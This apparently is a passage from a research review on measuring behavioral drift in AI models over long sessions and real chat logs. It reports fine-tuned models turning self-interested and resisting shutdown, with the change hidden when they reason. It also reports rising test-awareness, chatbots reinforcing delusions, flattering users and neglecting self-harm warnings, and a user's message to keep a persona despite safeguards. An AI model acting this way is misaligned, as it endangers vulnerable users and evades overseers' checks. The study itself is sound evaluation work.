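The differences add up to 5.9, so the gap is 5.9 / 5, or 1.18. Half of it comes from the question about debugging. After thousands of steps spent fixing code, "yes" may describe the session accurately, whereas the filler contains no debugging. Under the rubric, both a true report and an invented memory get a low score. Without that question, the gap would be about 0.73, which is still large.

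In most of the experiments, a sentence before each probe asks the model to set the coding task aside. The researchers omitted it here to check whether it was causing the first-person answers. Including the sentence lowered the average score after the session from 0.92 to 0.66, so it has some effect, but the gap clearly does not depend on it.

The researchers tested 23 models on the main session, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 both had gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama averaged about 2.6 in both contexts because it kept hedging after the session. Opus averaged about 0.9 in both because it was already making first-person claims after the filler, so its score had little room to fall.

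As a control, the researchers asked factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" The gap was exactly zero for 21 of 22 models and −0.20 for DeepSeek V3, which had returned some empty answers. So a long session does not lower the score of every answer, but this is a weak control because "56" contains no first-person claim for the judge to mark down. Questions like "Who are you?" are a stronger control because they invite a personal tone but have factual answers. In six models with clear drift, the average gap was 0.09 on those questions and 0.61 on the coding questions.

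### When judges agree and when they don't

GPT-5 rescored 190 of the answers, one per model for each coding question in each context, across 19 models. Its score matched Sonnet 4.6's on 61.1% of them and was within one point on 93.7%. Kappa was only 0.42, partly because it counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement. The mean gap was still +0.32 with either judge's scores.

The two judges' average gaps match, but the judges disagreed substantially about individual models. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of +1.00 with one judge and +0.20 with the other, and Haiku 4.5 had gaps of +0.80 and −0.20. The two judges' gaps for the same model differed by 0.34 on average, slightly more than the mean gap, but the differences went in both directions and canceled out in the averages.

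Each model's gap in this audit is based on five answers per context, so a one-point change to one answer moves it by 0.2. When the researchers collected 25 answers to each question from Haiku 4.5, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82, and the reversal disappeared. Part of the original problem arose because GPT-5 had sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning before finishing its verdict.

Both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00 in the small audit, but with 25 answers per question, collected through a different provider, the gaps were +0.44 and +0.54. In the small audit, both judges scored the same few answers, so adding a second judge could not correct for an unrepresentative sample. In another experiment, a single trial suggested that session text made Sonnet 4.6 take 5.6 times as long per turn on a new programming task, but over three trials the model was slightly faster with the session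 text.

Collecting more answers does not resolve every disagreement. The researchers later measured Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions and had five judges score the answers. The mean gap ranged from −0.116 with a GPT judge to +0.166 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. At least some judges' biases must therefore have affected the two kinds of answer differently, so they did not cancel out of the gap. The consensus of all five judges was +0.037, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.064, but the consensus of the two most extreme judges was indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that Sonnet 5 changes at all is therefore weak.

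All five judges ranked four models in the same order. Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap (+0.62 with the Sonnet judge), followed by GPT-5.5 (+0.49), Sonnet 5 (+0.16) and Opus 4.8 (+0.04). A researcher could use any of these judges to find which model changes most, but not to tell whether a model with a small gap changes at all.

In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models, using ten sessions and the Sonnet 4.6 judge:

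| Model | Drift gap | 95% confidence interval | Sessions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.20 | 1.07 to 1.32 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.16 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 | +0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 4 of 10 |

Opus 5's gap is more than four times the spread between judges for Sonnet 5, so another judge would be unlikely to erase it. The gap for Fable 5.1 is smaller than that spread and could reflect a judge's bias. Such a bias would recur in every session, so the fact that the gap was positive in every session doesn't rule it out. The contrast between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

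### Does the text fingerprint confirm the judge?

To guard against a biased judge, the researchers also computed six features of each answer with a program. Three use word lists:

- **Hedging** counts phrases such as "I don't have", "as an AI" and "I can't" per 100 characters.
- **Preference** counts phrases such as "I love", "I think" and "I recommend" in the same way.
- **Commitment** is 1 if the answer contains a listed name, such as Python, Mozart or chess, along with a preference phrase and no hedging phrase. Otherwise it is 0.

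The other three features are the number of em dashes, the number of paragraph breaks and the logarithm of the answer's length. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of features along which the answers vary most. In 600 answers from Sonnet 4.5, this combination explained 35% of the variance, and answers that the judge rated as drifted tended to fall at one end. The researchers describe the judge and the fingerprint as two independent measurements that agree.

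The two methods are less independent than that suggests. The rubric gives 0 to a committed first-person claim with no hedge, and the commitment feature is nearly the same definition written as a word list. The judge's example of a fully hedged answer begins with the first phrase on the hedging list. If an answer says "I don't have preferences", both methods will normally count it as hedged, whether or not that phrase is a good sign of the model's usual character. The program doesn't use the judge's labels, so it can't reproduce the judge's individual mistakes, but it can share the assumption behind the rubric.

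The lists also misclassify some sentences, as word counts usually do. "I can't recommend Rust highly enough" counts as hedging. "I'm Claude, and I recommend adding a test" counts as a committed preference because "Claude" is one of the listed names.

The formatting features are not part of the rubric's definition of drift, and paragraph breaks had the largest weight in the combination. This is better evidence that the answers really changed, but it shows only a change in style. To test the overlap, the researchers could drop the three word-list features and see how well the rest separate the judge's scores. They could also rewrite hedges in words that are not on the list, such as "favorites don't really apply to me", and check whether the judge still gives a 3.

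In a separate task that shared no wording with the rubric, the researchers asked models for one line of code with no introduction or formatting, and a program checked the result. After session text, all four Claude models in this test complied far less often and wrote answers at least ten times as long, including Opus 4.1, which had no drift gap. Models from other companies kept to the format, although many of them had large drift gaps. The two measures probably do not reflect a single underlying change, since some models changed on only one of them.

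The researchers also tested a reminder, a short message telling the model it had no aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a terse answer. Judge scores rose to nearly 3 on almost every model, including those with no gap. This shows that the rubric responds to an induced change, though the reminder practically supplies the wording that scores well on it. On strict formats such as CSV and JSON, Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of checks without the reminder, 90.2% with it, and 89.4% after a similar exchange that did not mention persona. Format failures therefore became less common after any tidy recent example, whereas rubric scores were 0.91 points higher after the reminder than after such an exchange.

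### An early shift instead of a gradual one

A gap at one step compares two contexts, and is not by itself a change over the course of an interaction. For that, the gap has to grow or shrink as the session goes on. The researchers measured it at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the main session:

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
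| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of Sonnet 4.5's gap appeared after a single message. The other two models that changed, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, had done so by step 25, and their gaps then fluctuated without a clear trend. The researchers interpret this as immediate onset in Sonnet 4.5 and delayed onset in the other two, but the measurements are noisy. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, so the design reliably detects only gaps of about 0.6 or more. If the measurements are independent, Haiku's rise between steps 1 and 5 could easily be chance, and Sonnet 4.6's rise is borderline.

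The evidence is clearer in the larger corpus, where none of the 57 sessions showed a detectable trend in Sonnet 5's gap. Across all the sessions, the gap was 0.041 points larger in the first third than in the last third, so if anything it shrank. Compaction also made little difference. In 169 before-and-after comparisons, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, with an interval that included zero.

Most of these measurements used a fixed-size window of session text, so the amount of context did not grow between checkpoints. In a test with the full sessions, the gap changed by +0.01 from beginning to end, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.18. This interval is too wide to rule out a gradual change as large as Sonnet 5's average gap.

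The researchers also replaced the session with a shuffled version of itself and with an unrelated real session. The scores changed by only 0.018 and 0.013, respectively. The session's specific content and order apparently did not matter, as long as the text looked like a coding session. By the definition of behavioral drift used here, the result is mainly an early offset that comes from the kind of text in the context, not an effect that builds up over thousands of steps.

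### The choice of filler

The gap also depends on what the session is compared with. Sonnet 5's gap was +0.165 against the standard filler, +0.200 against pseudo-Latin text, and +0.684 against a fresh conversation. If those figures are comparable, about three-quarters of the drop from a fresh conversation also occurs after irrelevant filler.

Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Comparing with a fresh conversation tests whether a model late in a session behaves as it did in a short pre-release test, while comparing with filler tests whether the content of the work changed it. The same model looks four times as changeable in one comparison as in the other, so calling both results "drift" without naming the control would be misleading.

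The filler text used to lengthen a session can itself affect behavior. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied Ada, an AI agent that receives a long description of its identity at the start of every session. Tanner sampled its answers to a few fixed probes and measured how much the answers differed between probes. After a long stretch of repeated bureaucratic text, the differences shrank, which looked like a gradual loss of character. With varied text, Tanner found no measurable change through 150,000 tokens, so the earlier result had come from the repetition rather than the length.

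Looped filler could distort the drift gap by changing how much a model hedges. Less hedging would lower the control score and hide a real effect, while more hedging would create a false one. *ContextEcho* found similar results with two kinds of filler, which is somewhat reassuring, and using several kinds is an easy precaution.

### Restoring the activations without restoring the behavior

If drift along the Assistant Axis, away from the model's usual character, caused the first-person answers, pushing the activations back along the axis should restore the hedging. The researchers tested this on Qwen 3 32B with session text in its context. They added the axis direction to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answers, using progressively larger amounts.

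The activations returned toward their usual range, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points instead of rising as expected. The correlation between the two was −0.80, but this could be chance because the experiment had only four settings, including one with no push. The larger pushes might also have affected the score by making the answers less fluent, which the researchers did not check, and a different layer could give a different result.

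The choice of measure may help explain why coding conversations looked stable in *The Assistant Axis* but not here. A model's internal state can stay close to its normal range while its answers become more personal. The earlier conversations were much shorter and had different users, which may also explain the difference.

### Changing a model by known amounts

None of the experiments on session text has ground truth for how much the model changed. Kaplan's fine-tuned models come closer to providing it. Fine-tuning is not behavioral drift, but the procedure is a good example of how to check a measuring instrument.

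Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with a mix of correct and subtly harmful answers. The share of harmful answers, called the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The 0% version is the reference, because training on harmless data can change a model too. After training on correct answers alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's.

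The experiment scored the model's answers to three sets of probes, not its medical advice. The first set had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and tested self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources that its task did not require. The second tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and the third used 35 harmful requests. An LLM classifier labeled each answer as aligned or not, and drift was the difference in the share of aligned answers.

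The first check was the null test described earlier. Self-interest scores for two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The test did not cover variation between servers, which changed readings of one unmodified model by up to about 3 points.

When the classifier labeled 600 answers a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision much more than improving the classifier would.

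This is compatible with Messing's finding that the choice of judge matters a great deal, because Kaplan ran one classifier twice, whereas Messing compared different judges. The five judges of Sonnet 5 illustrate that a consistent error can change the sign of a small gap, and adding more questions would not remove that error.

The smallest change that the design would detect 80% of the time depends on the model and the behavior:

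| Model and setting | Self-interest | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 2.5 to 3.2 points | 11 to 15 points |
| Qwen without reasoning | 6.5 to 8.0 points | 22 to 23 points |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 points | 20 to 21 points |

Qwen with reasoning gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and small drops were easy to see. A rate that high would also have hidden an improvement. Measuring rare behaviors requires far more data. A study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

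Averaging over different behaviors can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with seven behaviors, the fully harmful dose changed the overall score by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan wrote new questions before measuring self-interest again, because picking the behavior with the largest drop tends to exaggerate the drop. The second estimate of the drop was 12 points.

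### How reasoning kept the change out of the answers

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the effect of the harmful training depended heavily on whether it did. The table shows the drop in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points. The last column is a reading of the model's activations along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the shift at the full dose:

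| Harmful share of training data | Drop with reasoning | Drop without reasoning | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, the classifier detected almost no change when the model reasoned before answering. An LLM judge that rated answers from 1 to 7 also detected almost none, with a difference of 0.02 points. When the same weights were used without reasoning, scores fell by 30.4 points on the classifier and 1.74 points on the judge's scale.

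The scorers may have been right, since they read only the final answers, which had barely changed. The scorers' agreement confirmed what the model wrote in that setting but could not show how it would behave in another. The judge's scale also left almost no room for higher scores, since 97% of the reference model's answers already received the maximum of 7.

In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drop shrank from 21 points to 5 when the model could reason for just 256 tokens, even though it often didn't finish. Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with filler. In that run, the drop was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with repeated dots, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. An earlier filler about planning a trip to Kyoto was unusable because most of the answers were about the trip.

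Only 6 of 349 answers at the 75% dose fit the suspicion that the model reasoned its way to a selfish choice and then concealed it, though the classifier was not designed to score reasoning. Kaplan suggests two other explanations. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Or reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to take effect.

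The internal readings showed the change earlier, but they also moved in response to harmless training. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, even though the correct advice did not make the answers more self-interested. Without the version trained on 0% harmful content for comparison, the readings would have produced a false alarm.

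Studies of long transcripts should record the reasoning setting for every turn. If a service shortens reasoning late in a session to save money, the model's behavior could change abruptly for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

Kaplan also tried an experiment closer to a long conversation, giving the unmodified Qwen 100 earlier medical exchanges written as if it had given the answers itself. Its self-interest score did not measurably change when all of those answers were harmful. However, the model ran out of tokens on 55 of 790 probes, compared with none after correct examples, so the score leaves out some of the affected cases. Reasoning was also on, the setting that hid most of the effect of training.

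### Why the first list of test-awareness words failed

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and two judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Kaplan therefore planned to count mentions of being tested in the model's reasoning. The first word list was too broad because it also matched passages in which the model was "evaluating" its options.

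LIWC has the same word-sense problem, but it is worse in reasoning text, where a model constantly weighs options. A list like this could also create a false trend. If a model faced harder decisions late in a session and evaluated more alternatives, it would appear to grow more suspicious of being tested.

Kaplan switched to a narrower list after seeing the data and therefore treats the counts as exploratory. Mentions of testing appeared on 11% to 15% of probes with the unmodified model and the medical versions. The figure rose to 39% after 100 correct examples in the prompt and 75% after 100 harmful ones. The harmful examples produced no measurable change in the answers, which could mean that awareness of testing had little effect or that it made the model behave better than it otherwise would have.

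### A known-dose test for long transcripts

Kaplan's dose is the harmful share of the training data, not the actual share of misaligned answers. A scorer should register more drift as the dose rises, but researchers can't tell from the dose alone how much more. They can run a more exact test by placing a known number of sycophantic replies in transcripts.

Researchers could start with a set of long transcripts and randomly choose replies from early and late turns. For each reply, they would write a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic version on the same topic and of similar length, and have people confirm which is which. Both versions need to be new, because if one were the original reply, a classifier might detect the editing instead of the sycophancy. The researchers would then vary the share of sycophantic replies they insert and have the classifier score everything without information about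 which turns they had edited.

Suppose 10% of early replies are sycophantic and the classifier has the error rates from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 throughout and a specificity that falls from 0.95 to 0.90. It reports 12.5% for the early turns. The late turns would give:

| Sycophantic late replies | True change | Reported late rate | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 17.0% | +4.5 points |
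| 20% | +10 points | 24.0% | +11.5 points |
| 30% | +20 points | 31.0% | +18.5 points |
| 50% | +40 points | 45.0% | +32.5 points |

The points lie on a straight line:

reported change = 4.5 + 0.70 × true change

The 4.5 points are false drift, and the slope shows that the classifier registers 70% of each real change. If the classifier reported a rise of 8 points in other transcripts with the same early rate, the best estimate of the true rise would be (8 − 4.5) / 0.70, or 5 points. Real results would scatter around the line, and the scatter between whole transcripts would show how small a change the classifier can detect. Varying the early rate as well would show whether the line depends on it.

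The zero dose also serves as a null test on turns that differ in topic, length and context. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would still need to score the same reply in both an early and a late context, as in the earlier check.

Edited replies may be more blatant than real sycophancy, which would make the classifier look more sensitive than it is, and the user's next message may no longer fit the edited reply. One alternative is to give the model a temporary instruction to accept false claims at randomly chosen turns, then delete the instruction from the transcript before scoring. The replies would be in the model's own words, and the user's later messages would respond to them. People would still have to label those turns, because the model might not follow the instruction every time.

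Researchers can vary the timing of an induced change as well as its size. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers a precedent, though it tested models rather than classifiers. The researchers gave models a pre-written record of a task in which the goal switched at step 16, then let them continue. Most models drifted after the switch, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. To test a classifier, researchers could arrange the same number of sycophantic replies as a sudden step at turn 100, a steady rise or an early offset, then check whether the scores recover the right shape and starting point.

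## Real chat logs and audits of deployed chatbots

Logs of real conversations show what happened when people used a chatbot for their own purposes, sometimes over thousands of messages, but they lack the fixed questions and control conversations of an experiment.

### Nineteen chat histories

Very long private conversations are hard to obtain. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group. Some believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had discovered new physics with its help, and one died by suicide. The messages come from 4,761 conversations. Half of these had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

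The researchers drew up 28 codes, each for a behavior such as the chatbot implying that it has feelings or the user expressing romantic interest. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly it showed each behavior. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes, but 9 for codes about harm and a few others, to reduce false alarms.

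The judge always received three earlier messages, so its context did not grow with the conversation. But such a short window could cause errors that depend on a message's position. Suppose a user opens with "let's write a story in which you are conscious". At turn 2, the judge receives this request along with the chatbot's claim to be conscious, and can classify the claim as fiction. By turn 150, the request is no longer in the window, and the judge may classify the same claim as sincere. Delusional content would then appear to increase. Moore and colleagues report that getting the judge to separate role-play from sincere statements took many rounds of revision.

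### What the hand labels can show

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 560 messages by hand. For each code they took 10 messages that the judge had flagged and 10 at random, and three people labeled each one. Agreement among the people was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.566, which looks almost as good, but the two halves of the sample give a different picture:

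| | Random half | Flagged half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| True cases, by human majority | 25 | 166 | 191 |
| True cases that the judge flagged | 76% | 99% | 96% |
| Judge's flags that the majority confirmed | 39% | 66% | 61% |
| Judge's kappa with the majority | 0.448 | 0.264 | 0.566 |

The pooled kappa is higher than the kappa for either half because the behaviors were much more common in the flagged half, and pooling counts the judge's ability to tell the halves apart as agreement. The pooled sensitivity of 96% is also too high, because messages chosen for having been flagged contain few misses. The random half gives a fairer estimate of 76%, but it has only 25 true cases, so the real figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 89%.

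In the random half, the judge flagged 49 messages and people found 25 true cases, so the judge's raw rate was about twice the human rate. The errors varied a lot by code. People confirmed 13 of the judge's 14 flags for claims of sentience, but only 4 of its 13 flags for the chatbot ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation. The judge applied the grand significance code to over a third of all chatbot messages. People also agreed poorly with one another about this code (kappa of 0.17), so the errors may come as much from its definition as from the judge.

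Two researchers read every message flagged for the two most sensitive codes. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, so the raw count for violent thoughts was 62% higher than the confirmed count. They did not look for missed cases.

The study does not describe balancing the sample by position in the conversation or report errors by position, so it is unclear whether the judge was equally accurate early and late. Splitting the 10 random messages per code into early and late ones would leave only about five of each. The labels are therefore good evidence that these behaviors occurred, often in large numbers, but a rising curve drawn from them could result from changes in the judge's error rate. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages that people will then label.

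Larger studies of ordinary chat logs have similar gaps. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, one of the researchers hand-labeled 194 conversations as asking, doing or expressing. The classifier found 78% of the conversations the researcher labeled "expressing", but the researcher agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels. The classifier therefore used the label about 2.2 times as often as the researcher did (0.78 / 0.35), and the study treats the classifier's figure for "expressing" as an upper bound.

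*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) comes closer to what a study of drift needs. Because long conversations can change topic midway, its classifier labels each message separately, with five earlier turns as context. To validate the labels, a researcher checked one message from each of 100 conversations, but the sample included only messages whose label matched that of the whole conversation. It therefore excluded every message where the classifier detected a departure from the main topic, and those messages would matter most in a study of drift.

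### Remaining length is not drift

One of the most striking results in the delusion study is that conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. For each code, the researchers fitted a regression:

log(messages remaining) = constant + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

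The ratio of remaining lengths is e raised to the power β₁. The result mainly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations than in short ones, and it doesn't establish that they keep people talking. This is because the regression controls for the fraction of the conversation completed, and at any given fraction, remaining length depends only on total length. At the halfway point, for example, 50 messages remain in a conversation of 100 and 500 remain in a conversation of 1,000.

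Moore and colleagues allow that romance may prolong conversations or that long conversations may lead to romance. People who want a romantic companion may also talk for longer from the start. The regression also doesn't show that romantic messages become more frequent as a conversation goes on, since they could be equally common throughout.

A few heavy users also strongly influence results like this. One participant accounts for 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total. The judge found romantic interest in about 22% of all chatbot messages, but the average of the participants' individual rates was 9%. The researchers clustered their standard errors by participant, which widens the error bars but doesn't compare each person's long conversations with their short ones.

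### How early endings can look like drift

Plotting the average score at each turn over many conversations can show drift when no conversation has changed. Suppose a chatbot is sycophantic in 30% of turns with 50 of its users and in 10% of turns with another 50, and both rates stay constant. The users who get less flattery tend to leave sooner:

| Turns | Conversations at 30% | Conversations at 10% | Average rate |
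|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 50 | 20.0% |
| 51–100 | 40 | 20 | 23.3% |
| 101–150 | 32 | 8 | 26.0% |
| 151–200 | 27 | 3 | 28.0% |

The average rises from 20% to 28%, although the model behaves the same way throughout every conversation. The rise would appear even with a perfect classifier.

The simplest check is to follow the same conversations from start to finish. The 30 that reach turn 200 had the same 28% rate in their first 50 turns, so the drift disappears. A regression that gives each conversation its own baseline works much the same way and also uses the shorter conversations. The result describes change within conversations that lasted long enough to show it, and these may not be typical.

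Even this can fail if people leave because of what the model has just said. If users often quit right after the model contradicts them, the last few turns of a conversation will contain more contradiction than earlier turns. Sycophancy would then appear to fall from the first third of each conversation to the last, again without any change in the model. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing fixed turn numbers instead of fractions and leaving out the final turns.

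Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied how people's use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed over six months in 2024. The average length of users' sentences, a rough measure of complexity, rose to about 1.5 times its initial level. Most of this rise came from new users, who wrote longer sentences from the beginning. Among about 12,000 individual users followed over time, message complexity rose by only 6% to 10%, so people learning to write better prompts can't account for most of the overall rise. The study measured change across conversations rather than within one, but changing composition affects an average the same way in both cases.

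This finding doesn't depend on an LLM judge, since a program can measure sentence length. The measure of whether the chatbot completed the user's task is much weaker. Two human labelers agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.25, and the judge agreed with them at kappas of 0.29 and 0.12.

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that many researchers use because company logs are private. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users, and its later data contained many templated requests, apparently sent by programs. An average drift rate from WildChat might therefore not apply to ordinary users.

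### Who is steering the conversation?

Users often push a chatbot toward the behavior that researchers later observe. One participant in the delusion study had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. A change that began in an earlier conversation can then appear in the first turn of a new one.

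A saved transcript can also omit some of the user's steering. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree and adds a branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers had to keep one branch, usually the one the user was on last. If a user kept regenerating a reply until the chatbot agreed, the transcript would leave out the earlier replies, and the chatbot would look more compliant than it was.

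Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two sides' influence in nearly the same logs. Their model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the earlier messages that did. Each earlier endorsement adds to the log-odds of another one, and its effect fades by a constant proportion with every turn:

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves |
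|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

A user's delusional message strongly predicted a delusional reply, but the effect was brief. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect over time, raising the log-odds by 1.09 on average, which roughly triples the odds. The statistical model fitted the data clearly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

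This pattern shows only that earlier labels help predict later ones. It is consistent with users starting delusional exchanges and chatbots keeping them going, which would be a kind of drift caused by the model's own accumulating text. But if both sides spend 50 turns on the same mystical theory, each delusional message will predict the next even if neither side influences the other. The judge also read the three preceding messages when labeling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could affect the label of the user's next message. Repeated mistakes by the judge, such as taking one user's metaphors literally, would also look like persistence. When people checked the labels, about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages labeled delusional turned out not to be. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as correct and can't establish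 causes.

An assistant's influence on the user's messages is detectable even when the "user" is a program. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) kept the simulated user and its goals fixed, varied the assistant, and trained a classifier to identify the assistant from the user's messages alone. In conversations with at least two user messages, the classifier chose correctly between two assistants 51.3% to 55.4% of the time. This is barely above the 50% expected by chance, but it means that the later questions in a conversation partly depend on the model under study.

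Drift is also harder to measure when the model changes partway through a user's logs. Among messages in the delusion logs whose model is identified, 81% involved GPT-4o and 12% GPT-5, and some participants' logs cover more than two years. ChatGPT's export files record which model wrote each reply, so researchers can check whether a shift in behavior coincides with a change of model. Files saved as PDFs or Word documents don't record the model, and the researchers could not identify it for nine of the 19 participants.

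### Audits with simulated users

A simulated user removes some of these problems, because every model gets the same opening messages and every conversation has the same length. In Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, a language model plays a user for 20 turns, starting from one of 30 opening messages about subjects such as mania, conspiracies and AI consciousness. GPT-5 then grades the tested model's replies for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, pushback and delusion reinforcement.

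In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used 14 of these openings to test ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They ran each opening on both models through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the software interface that most researchers use, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The model Kimi K2 played a trusting "seeker", and research assistants copied the messages across by hand for the website tests. Two assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviors, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

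On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.85. The averages don't show how referrals changed during the conversation. ChatGPT-4o's peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. A user who became steadily more delusional would therefore have received less help from ChatGPT-4o over time and more from ChatGPT-5.

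The website had only 14 conversations per model, so a few of them could have shaped these curves. In one, ChatGPT-5 kept recommending a crisis line until the simulated user agreed to call. The user then kept chatting while reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at a hospital. Simulated users can start to behave unrealistically late in a conversation, which may partly explain the tested model's late replies.

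The API was a poor substitute for the website when testing ChatGPT-4o. The model's score for help referral was 0.81 on the website and 0.02 through the API. It also reinforced delusions much more through the API early on, but this gap closed by about turn 15. The website may add instructions or safety filters. OpenAI has also said it may route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. If so, the model could change partway through a conversation, just as the user became distressed, and a reader might mistake the switch for drift.

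Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with Spiral-Bench's August results for the same 14 openings. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but much more positive behavior than negative in October. The endpoint's name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", refers to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using, so the underlying model could have changed between the tests. Different people ran the two sets of tests, but the ChatGPT-4o endpoint gave similar results both times, so a difference in procedure is a less likely explanation.

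### Does agreeing with the judge make it accurate?

The two human graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at 0.41 with each other, while GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.51 with one grader's and 0.50 with the other's. GPT-5's higher correlations are what we would expect if all three sets of scores reflect the same thing and GPT-5's are less erratic.

If each score is a common signal plus that grader's own random error, the correlation between two graders is the product of their correlations with the signal. If the two people are equally good, each has a correlation of √0.41 = 0.64 with the signal, and the judge's correlation with it is about 0.505 / 0.64 = 0.79.

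So the judge may well be the most consistent of the three raters, but they may all be responding to something other than the behavior itself. Ornate language led one assistant to think that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, but the assistant changed that view after reading the reply more closely. If such language tends to raise everyone's scores, the judge and the humans will agree partly because they share a bias, and the calculation would count that bias as signal.

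The judge's advantage also nearly disappears when the graders are compared only on whether a behavior was present. On that measure, Kirgis and colleagues found a kappa of 0.415 between the two people, and 0.444 and 0.408 between the judge and each of them. Much of the judge's apparent advantage may therefore come from how the graders counted and weighted repeated instances. The two people also agreed much more on some behaviors than on others, with a kappa of 0.73 for help referral but 0.195 for sycophancy. The finding about the timing of referrals thus has much firmer support than any similar curve for sycophancy would.

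The study's main comparisons between models were the same whichever grader the researchers used. To check whether the judge is accurate, they would need a better standard than two hurried readings, such as labels from experts who discuss each disputed reply without knowing its turn number.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real users' conversations. The researchers took 589 passages of up to 20 messages from 18 of the people in the delusion logs. For each user message in a passage, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. After a judge scored the reply, they discarded it and continued with the original transcript, so every model responded to the same history.

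They could also lengthen the history without changing the latest message. In passages where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the basic history and in 41.1% when the history included 350 more of the original messages. Some of the replies counted as failures may have been reasonable, since not every reply in such a passage necessarily called for a warning, but that alone would not explain the rise.

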